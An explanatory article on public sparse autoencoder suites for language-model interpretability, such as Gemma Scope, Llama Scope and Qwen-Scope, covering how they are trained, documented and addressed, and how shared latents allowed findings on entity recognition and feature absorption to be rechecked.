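# Public sparse autoencoder suites such as Gemma Scope as shared reference artifacts

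## What is a public sparse autoencoder suite, and why would anyone call it a reference?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, from a few components in a large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs to split that activity into pieces they can inspect one at a time. A public suite is a published collection of trained SAEs for one model or model family, covering several layers, sizes and degrees of sparsity. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its open Gemma 2 models in the summer of 2024. *Llama Scope* (2024) followed for Llama 3.1 8B, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) for seven Qwen models. Anyone can download these SAEs, so unconnected groups now study the same components.

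### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises each vector. The numbers at any point inside the model are its activations. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but provides the input to every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that Gemma Scope covers, the residual stream holds 2,304 numbers for each token.

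The MLP contains thousands of neurons, units with one activation number each. Many neurons do not line up with a single concept, although researchers in the early days of the field hoped they would, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the suite, *Gemma Scope* (2024). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, called a direction. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

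Bricken and colleagues also show how a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

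Work from 2026 has narrowed the case against neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, more than half of all transcoder activity came from components that closely matched a single neuron. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder components, but they were harder to interpret over their full range. Neurons also almost never singled out specific two-word phrases, while transcoder components did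 so for about three quarters of the phrases tested.

These results concern the MLP, but many published SAEs are trained on the residual stream, which has no neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream's axes, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, so researchers need another way to find meaningful directions.

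### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. Given an activation vector x with n entries, the encoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Training sets the two matrices W and the two bias vectors b. The numbers inside the encoder's brackets are the pre-activations, and the activation rule σ turns most of them into zero. The result, f(x), has M entries, one for each latent, and M is much larger than n. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, then adds up the results and its bias to produce the reconstruction x̂.

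Researchers do not specify in advance what the latents should capture. They only choose a loss for training to reduce. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of nonzero latents multiplied by λ. A larger λ gives a sparser description but a worse reconstruction.

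The activation rule determines which latents can fire. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They paired it with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the activation values instead of the number of nonzero activations. The sum is easier to train on, but the penalty grows with the size of each activation, so training shrinks large values below their proper size. ReLU has a further weakness, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a toy case. In it, a pre-activation is high when a concept is present, and low but sometimes still positive when the concept is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the encoder bias removes them but also makes every genuine value too small.

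*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids the penalty by using a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the squared error. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold θ. Pre-activations above θ pass unchanged and those below become zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

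Suppose a model's activation vector is x = (1.0, 0.2), and the encoder of a sparse autoencoder with three latents gives pre-activations of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 for every latent, only latent 1 fires. If its direction is (1, 0) and the decoder bias is zero, the reconstruction is (0.9, 0) and the squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Plain ReLU would also activate latent 2, at 0.3. If latent 2 has the direction (0, 1), the reconstruction becomes (0.9, 0.3) and the error drops to 0.02, but two latents are now active. Gemma Scope's loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, so it is 0.05 + λ for the first reconstruction and 0.02 + 2λ for the second. The first is lower whenever λ exceeds 0.03. TopK gives the first reconstruction with k = 1 and the second with k = 2, and x alone does not determine which is right.

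JumpReLU thresholds are awkward to train. If θ moves slightly, the same latents fire on almost every token and the loss stays where it was, so ordinary gradient descent has nothing to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the loss averaged over all tokens does change smoothly, because some pre-activations always lie right at the threshold. For latent i, the slope of that average is

(E[I_i | π_i = θ_i] − λ) · p_i(θ_i).

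Here π_i is the pre-activation and p_i(θ_i) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. I_i measures how much the reconstruction error would rise if the latent did not fire on a token whose pre-activation is right at the threshold. Training lowers the threshold if I_i is greater than λ on average over such tokens, and raises it if the average is less. In practice the team estimates the slope from tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ_i. On Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs of equal sparsity, and human raters found the latents of both about equally interpretable.

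### Width, L0 and the quality of the reconstruction

The width of a dictionary is its number of latents, M. Some of these may be useless. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents stopped firing without countermeasures, but they reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. With TopK, the designer sets it directly, and *Qwen-Scope* offers values of 50 and 100. With JumpReLU, it depends on λ, though *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor suite for the Gemma 3 models, changed the penalty to pull L0 towards a chosen target. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of 262,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most people looking for features connected to a behaviour. At those settings, roughly one latent in 5,000 is active on a given token.

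Two measures describe how well the reconstruction matches the original. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's average squared error divided by the average squared error of always guessing the average activation. If that guess had an average squared error of 0.5, an SAE with an average squared error of 0.05 would have an FVU of 0.1. Delta loss is how much the language model's prediction error rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

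SAEs with similar FVU can differ in delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable across the places in a layer where they trained SAEs, but delta loss was consistently higher in the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, whereas one MLP contributes only a small part of it, so the model can tolerate a larger error in the MLP's output.

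The same measure can make an SAE look good or bad depending on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss caused by setting the same activations to zero. But the remaining prediction error was what one would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Even perfect reconstruction would be weak evidence of an SAE's quality. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything by having a latent for every possible activation, but would reveal no structure. Both Gemma Scope papers acknowledge that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

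### Latents and features

A latent is a product of training and may or may not match anything the language model uses. To keep this distinction clear, Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Llama Scope* calls the SAE's hidden units features, and Google DeepMind's announcement of the first Gemma Scope refers to "more than 30 million learned features", though it adds that many of them probably overlap.

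An example from the same announcement shows why the distinction matters. One latent fires on "hot" in "hot cakes", on "socks" in "knock their socks off", and on parts of other idioms. Its direction and activation values are facts about the SAE. "Idioms" is a label that a person or, more usually now, a language model attaches after looking at the text where the latent fires. The claim that Gemma 2 has a concept of idioms and represents it along this direction is a hypothesis about a feature. Google DeepMind hopes that the SAE's best solution will turn out to be the model's real features. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models are composed of features at all or features are just a convenient description after the fact.

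### From a costly tool to common ground

Many research groups can train one SAE on one layer of a small model. A suite repeats that work at several places in each of dozens of layers, and at several widths and sparsity levels. Gemma Scope required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Other common tools require far fewer resources, including linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to activations) and steering vectors (which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour). Lieberum and colleagues write that before Gemma Scope, most SAE research dealt with small models or a single layer of a larger one, and some of the most ambitious SAEs were for proprietary models that outsiders could not examine. McDougall and colleagues still describe a comprehensive, high-quality suite as costly.

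Most groups therefore download SAEs that a few others have trained. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) presents Gemma Scope 2 as its tool for looking inside Gemma 3. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes newly trained SAEs and Gemma Scope dictionaries from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in its Gemma experiments, and identifies the Gemma Scope dictionaries by release name, layer, width and L0. Adding a latent's number to these details identifies one direction that any reader can load and examine. A suite is a reference in the everyday sense that people can use it to point to the same thing. Laboratories use the word more strictly, for a material that is uniform and stable enough in stated properties to check or calibrate measurements against.

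Researchers who use the same suite still have to choose which of its dictionaries to use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the Gemma Scope SAEs labelled "canonical", which have an L0 close to 100, because people believe them to be reasonably useful. Nobody had defined canonical versions of Gemma Scope's transcoders, so the researchers picked them by hand, and their choices for the first eleven layers range in L0 from 70 to 115. Both choices are sensible, but they are based on custom and judgement.

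An operating standard would replace some of that judgement with a written, maintained rule for how to run a technique and when to accept its result. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed the existence and maintenance of such standards among the things a trial judge may consider before admitting expert scientific testimony. For SAEs, a standard might specify which layer and width to use for a given purpose, what text to run the model on, and how much evidence a label needs before anyone relies on it. A suite supplies the dictionaries that such a standard would cover. Could sharing a suite also serve the same purpose as the standard?

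## What has been released, and how do the suites differ?

Gemma Scope was the first of the large public suites. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it on 31 July 2024, and other teams have since built similar suites for other open models. The suites differ in which parts of a model they cover, how their makers trained them, and how much of that training the makers documented.

### The suites of 2024

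Gemma Scope covers all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. In each layer, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. They also covered the 27B model and the chat version of the 9B model, which was further trained to follow instructions, but only at the residual stream of three layers in each.

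Every site in the 2B model has dictionaries of two widths, 16,384 and 65,536 latents. In the 9B model, the widths are 16,384 and 131,072. For one middle layer of each model, the team also trained a series of residual-stream dictionaries, doubling the width at each step from 16,384 to 524,288. Researchers can use this series to study feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow dictionary seems to break up into several more specialised latents in a wider one. Each combination of layer, site and width comes in several levels of sparsity. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries, or more than 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately.

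The narrowest dictionaries trained on 4 billion tokens of text, the widest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. Training the whole suite took more than a fifth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. A single dictionary needed relatively little. The team could process a batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours. But the suite needed hundreds of such runs, and activations for each. For the 9B model, the activations for 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues stored them anyway, because keeping them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running Gemma over the text again.

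Because the training runs shared servers that kept replacing old data with new, runs that went at different speeds may have received different data, or the same data in a different order. Two dictionaries for the same site may therefore differ in more than their stated settings.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released Llama Scope in October 2024, hoping that open dictionaries would become "a common language for researchers". It has 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths (32,768 and 131,072 features). The dictionaries at one of the four sites are transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, so a quarter of the 256 are not strictly SAEs.

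*Llama Scope* also changes the activation rule after training, replacing TopK, which let the team set L0 in advance, with a fixed threshold that lets K latents through on average. A latent above the threshold is then active on a token regardless of how many others are stronger there.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released dictionaries for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and its own Pythia models. The model cards that describe them on the file-sharing site Hugging Face are only a few lines long. EleutherAI says it trained its first Llama 3.1 8B set on a public sample of the RedPajama v2 corpus, roughly 8.5 billion tokens. A second set uses the same text but a different training loss, MultiTopK, which according to EleutherAI lets people choose the sparsity level when they use a dictionary. The sets' names end in "32x" and "64x", the ratio of latents to entries in the activation vector. Llama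 3.1 8B's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so the dictionaries should have 131,072 and 262,144 latents, but the cards do not give these widths.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the relatives of the SAE

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer has dictionaries with 16,384 and 262,144 latents, and four layers in each model have more widths and L0 values to choose from. For one setting in these four layers, the release includes extra dictionaries that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a training run's random starting weights.

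In 2024, the team trained the first suite's chat dictionaries on ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in chat markers. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues instead took users' prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and generated replies with the Gemma models. They then continued training the base dictionaries on these conversations.

McDougall and colleagues also penalized latents that fire very often. Lieberum and colleagues had found a cluster of such latents in the first suite, and they are hard to assign a single meaning. A strong enough penalty eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

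Much of the new suite consists of relatives of the SAE. An ordinary SAE shows which concepts may be present at one point in the model, but not how the model got from one set of concepts to the next. Transcoders are better suited to that second task. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between the latents of two transcoders become linear, so it is easy to calculate how much one contributes to the other. Gemma Scope 2 has transcoders for every layer, including skip transcoders, which predict the MLP's output as

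ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x.

The last term multiplies the input directly by a learned matrix. It captures the linear part of the MLP's computation, and the latents capture the rest. At equal sparsity, skip transcoders predicted the MLP's output more accurately than plain transcoders.

Crosscoders reconstruct the activations of several layers at once, so a concept that persists across layers can have one latent instead of a near-copy in each layer's SAE. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 span four layers. Each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, so it cannot use later information to explain earlier activations. For the 270M and 1B models, the suite also includes cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of all the MLPs together. They need decoder weights for every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples their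 size.

In Matryoshka training, the latents in a dictionary form nested groups, starting with the earliest latents and growing to the whole dictionary, and each group must reconstruct the activation by itself. General concepts tend to end up in the early latents and specific ones in the later latents. The aim is to reduce absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one that should also have fired. McDougall and colleagues used this method for Gemma Scope 2 but mention it only in passing, while explaining how they initialised the multi-layer models. Their loss formulas have no term for it and so don't give the sizes of the nested groups.

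### Qwen-Scope and other suites of 2026

Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team behind the Qwen models, announced Qwen-Scope on 30 April 2026. The suite has 14 groups of dictionaries, two for each of seven models. Each group has one dictionary per layer, which adds up to 544 dictionaries. All of them read the residual stream, so the suite has none for attention or MLP outputs.

Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP weights on each token. For these, the team released sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, and others with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100. Width and L0 change together, so a researcher cannot tell which one caused a difference between the two sets. The autoencoders for the other five models come in both L0 values at a single width. All seven models are base models except Qwen3.5-27B, which is a chat model, so the suite has no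 base and chat versions of the same model to compare.

The *Qwen-Scope* paper is mostly about applications, such as steering a model's output or finding redundant questions in a benchmark. Its training section has no token count or reconstruction scores. It says the team removed extremely large activations before training. These occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which measured the reconstruction of six Qwen-Scope dictionaries, notes that the exact threshold for removal is missing.

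Such a threshold can greatly affect the FVU. Suppose that 999 tokens each have a squared distance of 1 from the average activation, and one token has a squared distance of 10,000. An SAE reconstructs the large one perfectly but leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each of the others. Its FVU is 499.5 divided by 10,999, or less than 0.05. Excluding the large token raises it to about 0.5.

In June 2026, a second Alibaba group described a suite for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries at three sites in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and in the residual stream of the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B. They used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational text, and promised to release the weights "in the coming months". At a fixed width, raising L0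 made little difference to how well the dictionaries reconstructed activations, but it generally helped the model keep its original performance when the reconstructions replaced the activations.

Individuals now publish suites too. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of its model, with 40,960 latents per layer. Each dictionary was trained on only 110 million tokens, all from programming, compared with 8 billion tokens of general text for most of Gemma Scope. The Qwen suite's maker built it to help train a small model that drafts text for the large one. It may work well for that purpose but be a poor guide to how the model handles poetry or law.

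### Comparing the suites

The table lists the five main releases. K stands for 1,024, so a width of 131,072 appears as 128K. The OpenMOSS team also writes this width as 128K, while Lieberum and colleagues write it as 131K.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | EleutherAI's Llama 3.1 sets | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
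| Chat versions | 9B, three layers | None | None | All five sizes | Qwen3.5-27B |
| Sites | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders for 2B | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | No list on the cards; an MLP in their example | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders, crosscoders | Residual stream |
| Widths | 16K to 1M | 32K and 128K | 128K and 256K, judging by the names | 16K to 1M | 32K to 128K |
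| Activation rule | JumpReLU | TopK, then JumpReLU | TopK | JumpReLU | TopK |
| Training text | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | SlimPajama (public) | RedPajama v2 sample (public) | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text; chats | Qwen's in-house pretraining text |
| Tokens per dictionary | 4, 8 or 16 billion | Not in the training section | About 8.5 billion | Not in the training section | Not in the training section |
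| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | Apache-2.0 | Not in the cards' text | CC-BY-4.0 | Custom, named "qwen" |
| Published evaluations | Delta loss, FVU, human and automated ratings of latents | Delta loss, explained variance, ratings of latents | None on the cards | Delta loss, FVU, automated ratings of latents | Tests of applications |
| Main source | Lieberum and colleagues | *Llama Scope* | EleutherAI | McDougall and colleagues | *Qwen-Scope* |

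Similar entries in the table can hide real differences. The OpenMOSS team's "explained variance" sounds like the complement of Gemma Scope's FVU, but the formula in the paper is

1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖².

The Llama Scope formula compares the squared error with the activation's squared length, whereas the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares it with the activation's squared distance from the mean. Suppose activations have an average squared length of 10 and their mean vector has a squared length of 4. Always guessing the mean then leaves an average squared error of 6. An SAE with an average squared error of 0.6 has an FVU of 0.1, or 90% of the variance explained. The Llama Scope formula gives 94% for the same SAE.

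"Attention output" can also refer to two different vectors. Lieberum and colleagues read the outputs of the attention heads before the layer's final matrix combines them, while He and colleagues read the result after that matrix. This may help explain why Lieberum and colleagues found the residual stream hardest to replace without harming the model, while He and colleagues found the attention output hardest. The results may not conflict, though, because the teams studied different models, and He and colleagues describe their measure in terms of how much of the original performance the model recovers.

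Even the L0 of a JumpReLU dictionary depends on the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes tests of Gemma Scope dictionaries on 128-token stretches of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A dictionary labelled with an L0 of 36 had 38.3 active latents per token, and one labelled 70 had 76.1. The gaps are small for this ordinary English prose, but might be larger for unusual text.

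### Gaps in the documentation

Retraining one of these dictionaries from scratch requires the text, the number of tokens and the training settings. Lieberum and colleagues describe the settings in great detail, including the batch size and the starting value of the thresholds. But *Llama Scope* lists Gemma Scope's training text as proprietary, so outsiders can only look for something similar. The OpenMOSS team used public text and kept the proportions of its parts, such as books and computer code. One of its download folders, *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXR-8x*, also has a file of training settings for each dictionary, but the training section of *Llama Scope* doesn't give the token count. EleutherAI's description is only a few lines long. It gives both a public text and a token count, which neither of the two longer papers does, but no L0 values or scores.

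The model cards for the Google suites are not a safe place to copy specifications from. The card for the residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, opens with a warning about "small labelling issues" and dictionaries that appear twice. In the Gemma Scope 2 card for the 4B chat model, Google describes one folder as holding SAEs for the 270M base model, and the citation section contains only the words "Paper link here". Researchers can check the configuration file that comes with each dictionary, which also gives its exact L0.

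Licences also limit sharing. McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 under CC-BY-4.0, as Lieberum and colleagues had done with the first suite. This licence lets anyone reuse and adapt the files if they give credit. *Llama Scope* has the similarly permissive Apache-2.0 licence, while the card for the widest *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries points to a custom licence. A dictionary's licence does not cover the language model it describes, and the dictionary is of little use without that model. Gemma 2, for example, has its own terms.

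### How a latent gets an address

Two groups can discuss the same latent only if both can find it. Most groups rely on two services to find latents, and neither belongs to the companies that made the largest suites.

SAELens is an open-source library for training and loading SAEs. A user gives it the names of a release and a dictionary in that release, and it fetches the matching file. The SAELens documentation uses the example of `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` and `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`. The library can also load SAEs from other libraries if someone writes a short program to convert their format.

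The list of "canonical" dictionaries, those with an L0 near 100, is a file in the SAELens code, so Google's card links to that file as it stood on 22 October 2024. Because another project maintains the list, anyone who reports using "the canonical SAE" should also record the L0.

People can look up individual latents on Neuronpedia, a website that describes itself as both a public database of data from inside models and a set of free tools that need no setup. Users can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors. In 2026 the site listed all the main suites except Llama 3.1's "32x" set, along with smaller releases, mostly by individual researchers, for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

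Each latent on Neuronpedia has an address in three parts: the model, the dictionary (which the site calls a source) and the latent's index. Neuronpedia's example, `gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232`, refers to latent 4232 in the Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents for the attention output of layer 3 in Gemma 2 2B. The latent's page shows the texts on which it fires most strongly and the words it makes the model more or less likely to produce. Many pages also have a label written by a language model. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether the latent responds, so another group can test a claim about it within minutes. They can also download the same data in machine-readable form, as Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains.

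A Neuronpedia address for a Gemma Scope latent contains the layer, site and width but not the L0, and Gemma Scope has several dictionaries for each such combination. For instance, the page at `gemma-2-9b/10-gemmascope-res-16k/12615` shows a latent with the label "references to source materials or documents", but only the configuration line further down shows that it comes from the dictionary with an average L0 of 113. On Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k* page, the same line points to a dictionary with an L0 of 41. The address works on the site because Neuronpedia has linked it to one particular file. A paper that mentions only "latent 12615 in Gemma Scope, layer 10, width 16K" doesn't identify which dictionary it used, and number 12615 is a different latent in each one.

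The dataset and example texts shown on Neuronpedia do not always match the text used to train a dictionary. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a public copy of the Pile, a large text collection, under "Dataset", but Lieberum and colleagues trained on text like Gemma 1's training data. The entry probably refers to the text used for testing, since the settings for some of the tests on that page list the same collection. On Neuronpedia's *llama3.1-8b · 4-llamascope-res-32k*, the field does match the training text, SlimPajama. The example texts can also be much shorter than those used in training. For one Llama Scope latent, Neuronpedia drew them from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, while the dictionary was trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Passages of 128 tokens cannot show a latent responding to something several hundred tokens back.

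## What have shared dictionaries let different groups find and check?

When a researcher reports a finding about a public latent, others can use the same latent to test it. Nobody seems to have published a count of the papers that rely on Gemma Scope, so it is unclear how many researchers use the suites this way. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and included a category for those that adopt or compare existing dictionaries. But that category covers dictionaries of every origin, and they warn that their counts do not show how common a practice is across the field. The studies below therefore illustrate what sharing makes possible without establishing how often it happens.

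### Latents for known and unknown names

A chat model asked about a basketball player who does not exist may admit that it has no information, or it may invent a birthplace. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Gemma Scope for latents that distinguish names the model knows from names it doesn't. They took the names of players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

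They then gave each latent a separation score, the share of known names it fires on minus the share of unknown names it fires on. A latent that fires on 70% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.6. To find latents that work for all kinds of names, they ranked each one by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the top latent for known names fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top latent for unknown names fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

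To find out whether these latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model. They added a latent's direction d to the residual stream x:

x_new = x + αd.

The strength α was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of x. With the unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When the team instead changed the model's weights so that nothing could write along this direction, the model declined much less often. Google DeepMind had trained the dictionaries on the base model, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism. They found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

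Two years later, Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, loaded the same two latents for Gemma 2 2B, 7957 in layer 13 for known names and 11898 in layer 15 for unknown ones. Both still separated known from unknown names on 800 names held back from the original search, with an AUC of 0.87 for the first latent and 0.75 for the second. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Steering with the unknown-name latent at a strength of 400 raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. This is below the original rate of almost 100%, but Che and Li used the lowest published strength, a different set of questions and a different way of classifying the answers.

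The original observations held up, but steering at this strength pushes a latent far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. To test whether the model uses these latents to decide whether to answer, Che and Li set the unknown-name latent to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of its usual activations. The share of declined questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. When they set the latent to the extreme value that the published steering reaches, the share rose by 12 points. Both edits changed only the last token of the name, while the published steering also changed the tokens after it, which probably explains why this rise was much smaller than the earlier one of 46 points.

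They also paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known names and swapped latent values between them. Before the swap, the model declined 41 more of the unknown-name questions. If the unknown-name latent caused this difference, copying its values into the known-name questions should make the model decline about 41 more of those. The model declined about five more, or 12% of the difference. Copying values in the other direction removed 7% of the difference, or about three questions. Swapping the known-name latent's values produced 5% of the difference in one direction and removed 20% in the other. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

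Another test used names with two forms, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used the common form. When Che and Li copied the whole activation vector from the common form to the rare one, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-name latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

A latent can steer a model well without carrying much of the natural difference, because a large edit may work through a route the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from a 2024 paper by Makelov and others. One part of a direction tracked a concept but had no influence on the output, while another part could influence the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

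The model may still use the two latents despite Che and Li's results, since removing one may change little if other parts of the model carry the same information. Che and Li also tested a direction computed without an SAE, by subtracting the average activation on known names from the average on unknown ones. Removing its contribution at the same token in layer 15 eliminated 61% of the difference in declined questions. The activations there clearly affect the behaviour, but the published latent seems to capture only a small part of that effect.

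Because Gemma Scope is public, Che and Li could test the same directions that Ferrando and colleagues had described. If the dictionary had been private, they would have had to train their own and look for similar latents, and any difference in their results might have come from the new dictionary.

### The word that a first-letter latent misses

Some claims about latents are easier to check because the right answer is obvious. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track a word's first letter. For every Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with a width of 16K or 65K, they compared the best latent for each letter with a linear probe trained on the same activations, and found that no dictionary matched the probe.

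In the layer 3 dictionary with a width of 16K and an L0 of 59, for example, latent 6510 fires on most words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of S-words that the latent fires on, and a perfect detector scores 1. But latent 6510 does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on other forms such as "SHORT".

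The model still represents the fact that "short" begins with S, and latent 1085 appears to carry that information. Chanin and colleagues used the probe's direction to represent "starts with S" and compared each latent's direction with it using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.12 for latent 1085 and about 0.6 for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other S-words, so the two contribute about equally along the S direction (5 × 0.12 = 0.6 for latent 1085 on "short", and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for latent 6510 on an ordinary S-word).

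To check this, the team set latent 1085 to zero while the model was naming the first letter of "short". This had a far larger effect on the model's preference for S over other letters than zeroing any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the S component from latent 1085's direction.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Because "short" starts with S, a dictionary with separate latents for the word and its first letter needs both to be active on "short". If the "short" latent includes the S direction, it can give the same reconstruction alone. This lowers Gemma Scope's loss by λ every time the word appears.

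They reproduced the effect with four artificial features whose true directions they knew. One feature was present in 25% of examples and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, a small SAE recovered all four. When they made one of the rarer features appear only with the common one, the SAE learned to switch off the common feature's latent whenever the rarer feature was present. With this absorption, the pair needs an average of only 0.25 active latents per example, while separate latents would need 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

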